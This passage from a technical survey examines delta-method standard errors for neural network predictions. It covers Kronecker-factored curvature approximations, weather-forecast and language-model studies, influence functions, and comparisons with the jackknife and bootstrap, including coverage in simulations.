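*Kronecker-factored* approximations (KFAC) keep some of the correlations within each layer. For a single training example, the loss gradient with respect to a layer's weight matrix is buᵀ, where u is the vector of the layer's inputs and b is the loss gradient with respect to its outputs. The layer's block of the curvature matrix is the average of uuᵀ ⊗ bbᵀ over examples, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. KFAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages, A ⊗ B, where A is the average of uuᵀ and B is the average of bbᵀ. The inverse of A ⊗ B is A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹, so computing it only requires inverting two smaller matrices.

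The replacement is exact if uuᵀ and bbᵀ are uncorrelated across examples. Suppose a layer has one weight, and u² and b² are both 2 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest. The true average of u²b² is 2, but KFAC gives 1 × 1 = 1, which doubles the variance. The *eigenvalue-corrected* version, EKFAC, keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ B but replaces each eigenvalue with the measured average squared gradient along its eigenvector, which gives the correct value of 2 in this example.

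Both versions ignore correlations between layers. In a chain of L layers with one weight each, f(x) = w₁w₂…w_L x, the data determine only the product of the weights. Treating the layers separately multiplies the variance by L, so with 50 layers the standard error is about seven times too large.

The table compares the storage for a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs.

| Approximation | Numbers to store | What it ignores |
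|---|---|---|
| Full block | 10¹² | Nothing within the layer |
| Top 2,500 eigenvectors | 2.5 × 10⁹ | Differences among the remaining eigenvalues |
| EKFAC | 3 × 10⁶ | Links between layers, errors in the eigenvectors |
| KFAC | 2 × 10⁶ | Links between layers, correlation of uuᵀ with bbᵀ |
| Diagonal | 10⁶ | All correlations between weights |

Nodet and George applied EKFAC to two image classifiers for CIFAR-10, a ResNet (a deep convolutional network) and a ViT (a transformer for images). They measured how well each variance separated wrong predictions from correct ones and compared the results with those of an ensemble of ten networks. They also tried formulas that treat every layer except the last as fixed and need no Kronecker approximation.

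| Method | ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Constant noise, all layers | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Sandwich, all layers | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Constant noise, last layer | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Sandwich, last layer | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The delta variances took minutes to compute, whereas the ViT ensemble took hours to train. Using all the layers helped in every comparison. But the scores measure only the ranking of predictions, and Nodet and George leave the effect of the approximate inverse on accuracy for future work. It could do harm in the leverage correction, for example, because an approximate leverage can exceed 1, while an exact one is always below 1. With a diagonal matrix and a small penalty, the average leverage approaches p/n, which is 220 in the example above.

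### A diagonal matrix for weather forecasts

Training often produces a diagonal matrix as a by-product. The widely used optimiser Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient to scale its steps. *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2025) reuses these averages as the diagonal of G, so computing the variance of a prediction requires one gradient computation and no additional training.

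Adam's running average of squared gradients must be rescaled before it can be used as the diagonal of G, because Adam squares the gradients of whole batches, not of single examples. Near a minimum, the average is the diagonal of G divided by the batch size B if the software averages the loss over the batch, and multiplied by B if it sums the losses, as the example code does. With B = 32, the uncorrected standard error is 5.7 times too large in the first case and 5.7 times too small in the second. The example code also uses half the squared error without dividing by σ². For σ = 0.1, this alone makes the standard error from G⁻¹ a hundred times too large.

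Schmitt and colleagues ran their main test on GraphCast, a neural network that predicts the world's weather six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by running repeatedly on its own predictions. To reduce computation, they retrained a smaller version with a 4-degree grid instead of a 0.25-degree one and half as many layers and hidden features. They also trained a convolutional network. They used data from 1979 to 2013 for training, 2014 to 2017 for tuning, and 2018 to 2021 for testing.

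The quantities of interest included rainfall, the cube of the wind speed (a stand-in for wind turbine output) and maximum temperatures near six capital cities, one to five days ahead. The networks were not trained on these quantities, but the delta method needs only the gradient of each one with respect to the weights, so one matrix serves for all of them. There were 126 quantities for each of the two networks, with about 6,000 test cases for each.

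They compared three estimates of uncertainty: the delta variance with a diagonal G, the spread of ten networks trained from different initial weights, and the spread of ten dropout samples. The three scores were:

- how fast the average error falls as one removes the forecasts with the largest predicted variance;
- the correlation between the size of the error and the predicted standard deviation;
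- the likelihood of the observed weather under a distribution whose variance is α + β × (predicted variance), with α and β fitted to the tuning data.

The ensemble scored best on average. The delta variance scored nearly as well with the least computation, and rescaling the contribution of each block of weights on held-out data improved its score further.

The evaluation does not measure coverage, and none of its scores can be used to detect a wrong scale. Multiplying every delta variance by 10,000 would leave the ranking and the correlation unchanged, and the fitted β would cancel the factor in the likelihood. The errors also include weather that no model could predict from the starting state. The ensemble is not a reference for the data variance either, because its spread reflects training variance. Dropout was at a disadvantage in the graph network because the network had been trained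 without it.

Schmitt and colleagues also tuned a constant added to the diagonal, choosing among powers of ten from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁹. When the constant is much larger than the entries of G, the formula ranks predictions by |g(x)|² alone. The good scores therefore do not show how much the curvature information contributed.

### Language models

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) adopt this limit for large language models in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. They replace Σ with the identity matrix, so the uncertainty of a prediction becomes |g(x)|². Developers rarely release the training data of such models, so an analyst would have to estimate the curvature from other text. They also argue that λI dominates H + λI in most directions of a large model, and cite a finding that iterative inversion on a model with 13 billion weights gave the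 same result as no inversion.

That argument holds for flat directions, but for familiar inputs the gradient is concentrated in the directions with large eigenvalues, as the digit classifiers showed. In a direction with h = 1 and λ = 0.01, replacing 1/(h + λ) with 1/λ overstates the variance 101 times. The length of the gradient also depends on how the weights are scaled. In the network f(x) = abx, |g(x)|² is 13x² at (a, b) = (2, 3) and 37x² at (1, 6), although both pairs give the same function. Weight decay reduces this problem by pushing |a| and |b| towards equality.

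To test the effect of unrepresentative data, Grünefeld and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million weights, to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They estimated the curvature from one group of related topics at a time, such as science or computing, and compared the resulting uncertainties with those from all 20 topics. Each partial estimate understated uncertainty on its own topics. The uncertainties from the partial estimates had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the all-topic uncertainties, while replacing the curvature with the identity matrix gave 0.98. A full curvature matrix for 66 million weights would take about nine petabytes to store, so the all-topic estimate must itself be a simplification.

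On small synthetic problems, the rank correlation between the squared gradient length and the uncertainty estimated from posterior samples ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. In a nonlinear regression it was 0.81, against 0.97 for a formula with the inverse Hessian, so including the curvature helps when the analyst can compute it. For question answering with large language models, a score that combined |g(x)|² with the spread implied by the predicted probabilities separated correct from wrong answers with a value of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the score was close to chance.

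Another approach restricts Σ to a small set of weights. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) fine-tunes a language model by adding the product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix. In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), Yang and colleagues apply Kronecker factors to these added weights. The factors still need compression to save memory. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and an adapter of rank 8, the thin matrix that receives the inputs has 32,768 weights, but its factor A has 16.8 million entries. Each prediction also requires backpropagation. The variance treats the pretrained weights as known, just as a last-layer formula treats the earlier layers. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that, in image-generating diffusion models, a last-layer covariance can understate uncertainty that arises in earlier layers.

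Researchers have run a compressed version of the low-rank method on an image classifier with 200 million weights, but they tested only how well it separated familiar images from images of unseen classes. The 13-billion-weight result concerns the inverse, not any standard error. Nilsen and colleagues bounded the numerical error of the delta variance for a network with 122,570 weights. One modern server can hold and invert the full matrix at that size, so computing an exact reference is feasible there but not at 66 million weights.

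## Comparing the delta variance with refitted networks

A delta variance may be wrong even when it is computed exactly. The direct check is to retrain the network on other data and measure how much its predictions change. Analysts rarely have other data, so they delete, reweight or resample the examples they already have and refit. The delta variance is itself what reweighting and refitting give when the weights change very little.

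### The infinitesimal jackknife

The *jackknife* estimates the variance of a prediction by deleting each training example in turn, refitting, and adding up the squared changes. The *infinitesimal jackknife*, which Jaeckel introduced in 1972, lowers each example's weight only slightly, so the changes can be computed with calculus instead of by refitting.

Let the training loss be (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ(θ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and every weight wᵢ starts at 1. At a minimum the gradient of this loss is zero, and it stays zero as the weights change and the minimum moves. Differentiating that condition with respect to wᵢ gives

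sᵢ/n + H ∂θ̂/∂wᵢ = 0, so ∂θ̂/∂wᵢ = −H⁻¹sᵢ/n

Lowering the weight of example i from 1 to 0 therefore changes the prediction at x, to first order, by

dᵢ = g(x)ᵀH⁻¹sᵢ/n

Statisticians call dᵢ, up to a factor, the *influence* of example i. The squares of the dᵢ add up to the delta variance with the sandwich covariance, g(x)ᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g(x)/n. When the model is just the mean of n outcomes, dᵢ is (ȳ − yᵢ)/n, and the sum is the sample variance divided by n, the textbook formula for the variance of a mean.

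Schmitt and colleagues prove this equality for any fit that has converged to a local minimum with an invertible Hessian, provided that the second derivatives are bounded. They also prove a version for the bootstrap, which refits the model to randomly reweighted data. If each example's weight is 1 − ε or 1 + ε with equal probability, then as ε shrinks, the variance of the refitted predictions divided by ε² approaches the same delta variance. At ε = 1, this scheme drops a random half of the examples and doubles the weight of the rest.

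The derivation does not assume a true parameter, a growing sample or a unique optimum, so it holds at any minimum that training reaches. However, the sum measures only how sensitive this network is to its data within one basin. Without the classical theorem, an interval built from it is not guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time.

An infinitesimal change in an example's weight can have a very different effect from deleting the example. If a network fits an outcome exactly, reducing that example's weight to 0.99 changes nothing, so its influence is zero. If the example is deleted, the network no longer has to fit that outcome, and the prediction could change a lot. For least squares, the exact effect of deletion is dᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ is the leverage of example i. The two effects agree when leverages are small and diverge as the fit becomes perfect.

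### Predicting the effect of one deletion

The influence formula predicts how deleting any one training example changes the test loss, so researchers can test it one example at a time. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, did this with networks of increasing size. For a given test input, they deleted each of the most influential training examples in turn, continued training from the final weights each time, and correlated the actual changes in test loss with the predicted ones.

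On the small Iris data set, with five hidden units and an exact Hessian, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular and needed 0.001 added to its diagonal. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the ordinary correlation was 0.95 for a convolutional network with 2,600 weights and 0.24 for a ResNet with 50 layers, both trained with weight decay. On CIFAR-10, however, the correlation for VGG13 was lower with weight decay (0.67) than without it (0.79).

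On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images they tried. Two more passes over the training data, with nothing deleted, changed the loss on one of these images by 0.68. Continued training can therefore change the loss enough to hide the effect of a deletion.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources:

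- a network retrained from its initial weights may reach a different minimum;
- the constant added to the Hessian's diagonal, known as *damping*, holds the weights near their current values;
- if training stopped early, retraining also continues the unfinished optimisation;
- the formula is a linear approximation;
- the software solves the linear system H⁻¹g only approximately.

Across tasks from regression to language modelling, most of the mismatch came from reaching a different minimum, damping and incomplete optimisation. Errors from the linear approximation and the solver were usually much smaller.

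Bae and colleagues then defined a quantity that the formula does approximate well, the *proximal Bregman response function*. It is the result of a refit that downweights one example while penalising changes in the network's weights and in its outputs on the training data. For squared error, the penalty on outputs is the squared difference between new and current predictions. The current weights minimise these penalties by construction, even if training stopped early. The table shows the correlation between influence estimates and the changes in test loss under each kind of refit, on handwritten digits.

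| Network | Retrained from the initial weights | Retrained from the final weights | Modified refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each correlation is estimated from 20 deletions, so its standard error would be about 0.23 if the true correlation were zero. Most of the correlations for ordinary retraining are therefore compatible with no relation.

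These results are weaker evidence against the delta variance than they seem. If the standard error of a prediction is 0.02 and n is 50,000, a typical influence is 0.02/√50,000, or about 0.00009. Changing the seed in the two-basin example moved the prediction by 0.10. Comparing the estimated influence of a single deletion with the result of retraining therefore mostly measures training noise. The sum of the 50,000 squared influences could be right even if no single influence can be verified, but it could also be wrong, so it needs its own test.

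Some later work deletes many examples at once, so that the effect rises above the noise. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses the *linear datamodelling score*, which is the correlation, across networks retrained on random subsets of the data, between the network's prediction and the sum of the influences of the examples in its subset. The paper avoids the Hessian by replacing the single fit with a posterior distribution. The derivative of the average prediction with respect to an example's weight is then minus the posterior covariance between the prediction and that example's loss. This method should predict retraining well if training by SGD resembles Bayesian inference, which Mandt and colleagues could justify only under restrictive conditions. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up one Newton step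 per deleted example. In least squares, that step is exactly dᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

The other approach uses the modified refit as the standard. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted it for language models, with a damped Gauss–Newton matrix in place of H. *Steering by Influence* (2026) gives the reason, which is that H is singular or has negative eigenvalues at the weights where training usually stops, so the original formula is undefined. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also compares its group estimates with the modified refit rather than with retraining.

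That choice is reasonable for finding mislabelled examples, where only the ranking matters, but it leaves out much of the variation that a standard error should measure. The modified refit holds the rest of the network in place, whereas a network trained on new data can change everywhere. Stronger damping reduces both the movement of the modified refit and the delta variance, but it does not affect how much retrained networks differ. Correlations also cannot show whether the delta variance has the right scale.

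### A hundred bootstrap networks

The bootstrap can be used to check the delta variance directly, because the standard deviation of predictions across networks refitted to resampled data estimates the standard error. Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of the Delta Method and the Bootstrap*, trained 100 such networks for each of the two small image classifiers on which they had developed their eigenvalue method. They also computed delta standard errors from 16 networks trained on the full data from different initial weights. For each of these 16 networks, they regressed the bootstrap standard error on the delta standard error across all test images and all ten classes.

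In the plotted comparison, the squared correlation between the delta-method and bootstrap standard errors was 0.94 on MNIST and 0.90 on CIFAR-10, with an intercept of zero. Their scales differed, with the delta method giving larger standard errors than the bootstrap on MNIST and smaller ones on CIFAR-10.

The networks' initial weights explain part of this. When each bootstrap network started from its own random weights instead of a shared set, the bootstrap standard errors rose. This brought them closer to the delta values on MNIST but further from them on CIFAR-10. Nilsen and colleagues attribute the increase to the networks reaching different minima. The delta method leaves out this variation because it evaluates its formula at only one minimum. The comparison also varied more across the 16 delta runs on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

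Another part of the mismatch probably comes from the formula. Nilsen and colleagues used the Bayesian variance, which in weakly determined directions is larger than the data variance that the bootstrap estimates. This would make the delta values larger than the bootstrap's, as on MNIST.

The high correlations are also less informative than they look, because the standard errors are for class probabilities. For the same error in the log-odds, a probability of 0.5 moves about 25 times as far as a probability of 0.99. This factor affects the standard errors from both methods, so they would correlate across images and classes even if the two methods gave different standard errors for the log-odds. A regression on the log-odds scale would be a harder test.

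The delta method was 4.6 times faster than the bootstrap on MNIST (54 minutes against 4 hours and 9 minutes) and nearly 6 times faster on CIFAR-10 (1 hour and 19 minutes against 7 hours and 38 minutes). The bootstrap used 50 networks, the number at which the results had stabilised. Almost all of its time went into training. Once the networks were trained, the bootstrap computed the standard errors for the MNIST test images in 3 seconds, while the delta method took 97, so the bootstrap would be faster overall for more than about a million predictions.

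### The implicit delta method

Kallus and McInerney compute the delta variance with a single extra refit and no matrix at all. They add a small multiple t of the prediction to the log-likelihood and maximise

Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) + t f(x; θ)

The additional term rewards the network for raising its prediction at x. If the data determine that prediction well, raising it costs a lot of likelihood and it hardly moves. If they determine it poorly, it moves further. Differentiating the condition for a maximum, as in the infinitesimal jackknife, gives ∂θ̂/∂t = H⁻¹g(x)/n, and hence

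∂f(x; θ̂)/∂t = g(x)ᵀH⁻¹g(x)/n

The delta variance is the rate of change of the prediction with respect to t. In practice, the analyst refits the network with a fixed t and divides the change in the prediction by t.

In the survival example, 90 of 100 patients survived, and the estimated ten-year survival rate is 0.349. Adding θ¹⁰ to the log-likelihood, so that t = 1, and maximising again raises the estimate to 0.362. The square root of the unrounded difference is 0.117, close to the delta-method standard error of 0.116.

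Their main theorem states that n times the estimated variance converges to g(x)ᵀI⁻¹g(x). It requires θ̂ to be consistent for a point in the interior of the parameter space, I to be invertible there, and the log-likelihood to have two continuous derivatives whose maximum near that point has bounded expectation. With a third derivative, t may stay constant or even grow, as long as t/n tends to zero. Another theorem covers some non-differentiable quantities whose expectation is smooth, such as the average unmet demand under a stocking rule.

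An over-parameterised network violates the condition on I, and the effect on the method depends on the flat direction. Rescaling symmetries do no harm, because they change neither the likelihood nor the prediction, and the method never inverts a matrix. But in the network with a ReLU unit that no training input switches on, the refit can increase the unit's output weight to raise the prediction at x₀ = 7 without lowering the likelihood. The weight then grows for as long as training continues. This growth is correct, since the variance is infinite, but a refit with a fixed number of steps would return a finite number that depends on the training time. If both fits include weight decay in the objective, the method gives the Bayesian variance instead.

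Like the ordinary model-based formula, the method gives a regression network a standard error of zero after a perfect fit and does not allow for noise that varies with the input.

Numerical precision is a practical difficulty because the refit measures a variance, not a standard error. If the standard error is 0.02, a refit with t = 1 moves the prediction by only 0.0004, and optimiser noise can easily exceed that. In simulations with a quadratic true function, Kallus and McInerney found that values of t below 0.01 did badly, while t = 0.512 beat the ordinary delta method. For their experiments, they set t to 1% of the training objective and averaged the prediction over several training steps. If that objective is the sum over all examples, as in the theorem, this t grows in proportion to n, slightly faster than the theorem allows.

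They also estimated the uncertainty of a classifier's average loss on held-out data. Across four data sets, the implicit method took 39 to 303 seconds and a bootstrap with 50 refits took 806 to 7,164, making the implicit method 18 to 29 times faster. This advantage shrinks as more quantities are needed, because the implicit method requires a separate refit for each one. Standard errors for 10,000 test images would take 10,000 refits, though each can start from the trained weights.

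### Agreement without coverage

Agreement with the bootstrap is evidence that a delta variance is right only if the bootstrap is right. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, examined it in linear regression, where the exact answer is known, and asked only for a good confidence interval for one coefficient. They considered two common versions:

- The *pairs bootstrap* resamples whole examples, as Nilsen and colleagues did.
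- The *residual bootstrap* keeps the inputs, adds randomly drawn residuals to the fitted values, and refits.

The residual bootstrap makes intervals too narrow for the same reason as the sandwich estimator, because overfitting shrinks the squared residuals by a factor of about 1 − p/n. The pairs bootstrap makes them too wide. Each resample contains only about 63% of the original examples, plus duplicates, which raises the ratio of parameters to distinct examples. If p/n exceeds 0.63, the resampled regression usually has no unique solution.

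The table gives the ratio of a coefficient's estimated variance to its true variance for least squares with normal inputs. The figures for the jackknife and the pairs bootstrap follow from formulas that El Karoui and Purdom prove in the limit of large n and p. The figures for the infinitesimal jackknife and the residual bootstrap follow from the size of the residuals.

| p/n | Infinitesimal jackknife (sandwich) | Residual bootstrap | Jackknife | Pairs bootstrap |
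|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.43 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.9 |

At p/n = 0.5, the sandwich delta variance and the residual-bootstrap variance are equal, and both are half the true variance. A nominal 95% interval based on either covers the true coefficient about 83% of the time. In El Karoui and Purdom's simulations with 500 examples, residual-bootstrap intervals missed the true coefficient in 10% to 15% of samples at p/n = 0.3 and in about 20% at 0.5. Pairs-bootstrap intervals almost never missed it at 0.5, but they were 80% wider than necessary. More data at the same ratio do not help. In simulations at p/n = 0.3, *Finite Sample Valid Inference via Calibrated Bootstrap* (2024) found the pairs-bootstrap distribution too wide and the residual-bootstrap distribution too narrow at every sample size.

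For least squares with normal inputs, the corrections are simple, such as multiplying the jackknife variance by 1 − p/n. El Karoui and Purdom show that this correction does little when some examples have much larger inputs than others. They also adjusted the weights of the pairs bootstrap to give the right variance, but at p/n = 0.5, a weight parameter of 0.95 instead of the correct 0.92 made the variance 30% too large. The correct value depends on the distribution of the inputs, and the bootstrap was supposed to avoid the need to know that distribution.

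A penalised network has no simple counterpart of p/n. For squared error, the average leverage (the effective dimension divided by n) is a better guide than the number of weights, and it approaches 1 when the network fits almost perfectly. Repeating an example has little effect on a refitted network that fits its resample exactly, so the pairs bootstrap amounts to training on a random 63% of the data. No standard result shows that the spread of such fits equals the data variance of the original network.

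Both methods also leave out the bias from weight decay. Bootstrap refits use the same penalty as the original fit, so in the weakly determined direction where weight decay shrinks a true value of 0.3 to 0.15, they scatter around the shrunken estimate about as widely as the delta method predicts. The methods agree, but the interval covers the true value only 15% of the time.

### Simulations with a known truth

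Analysts cannot use real data to check whether a confidence interval covers the true mean outcome at an input, because they never observe that mean. They can check how often *prediction* intervals contain new outcomes. In *Constructing Prediction Intervals with Neural Networks*, Contarino, Schubert Kabban and colleagues (2022) compared 20 ways of building these intervals on 11 data sets. Some used the bootstrap and others used *conformal inference*, which compares a candidate outcome with the network's errors on other examples. Conformal intervals reach the intended coverage on average if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and they need no assumption about the network. The study found that a conformal method using cross-validation gave the best trade-off between quality and computing time. However, good coverage of new outcomes does not validate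 the standard error, whichever method built the intervals.

A simulation with a known true function can, because the analyst can count how often the intervals contain the true mean.

Noise can easily dominate a test of prediction-interval coverage, as in an early example by Heskes, *Practical confidence and prediction intervals* (1996). Heskes trained 25 networks with eight tanh units on resamples of 50 simulated examples and stopped each one when its error on the examples left out of its resample began to rise. Each example is missing from about 37% of the resamples, so the left-out errors also give an estimate of the noise that overfitting does not shrink. The prediction intervals contained 65% of 1,000 new outcomes, against a target of 68%, while a simpler method based on training residuals reached 58%. Heskes attributes the improvement mainly to the left-out residuals, so the result is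 weak evidence about the bootstrap standard errors. The standard errors mattered in regions with few training inputs, where the intervals widened as they should.

Heskes acknowledges that his bootstrap confidence intervals are generally too narrow, because they assume that the networks are unbiased, whereas networks trained on limited data tend to flatten sharp peaks. He still prefers the bootstrap to methods based on the Hessian, partly because its refits include the variation from random initial weights.

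Kallus and McInerney ran the more demanding test of coverage for the mean. Their network had 50 tanh units, or about 150 weights. With 25 examples of a quadratic function and inputs spread over the whole range, the implicit and ordinary delta methods both had coverage close to 95%, even though the network had far more weights than examples, which is outside the conditions of their theorem. They then used 160 examples of a sine curve, with inputs in two separate intervals. The two methods still broadly agreed, so comparing them alone would not have revealed that coverage was at least 20 percentage points away from 95% across the inputs.

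The choice of true function also affects the result. Generating new outcomes from the trained network and refitting imitates the real application closely, but a penalised network is easier to recover than the real function because it has already lost part of the structure that the penalty removes. In the weakly determined direction, the simulation would take the fitted value of 0.15 as the truth, and the refits would average 0.075. The bias would be 1.5 standard errors instead of 3, and the simulated coverage would be 68%, when the real coverage is 15%.
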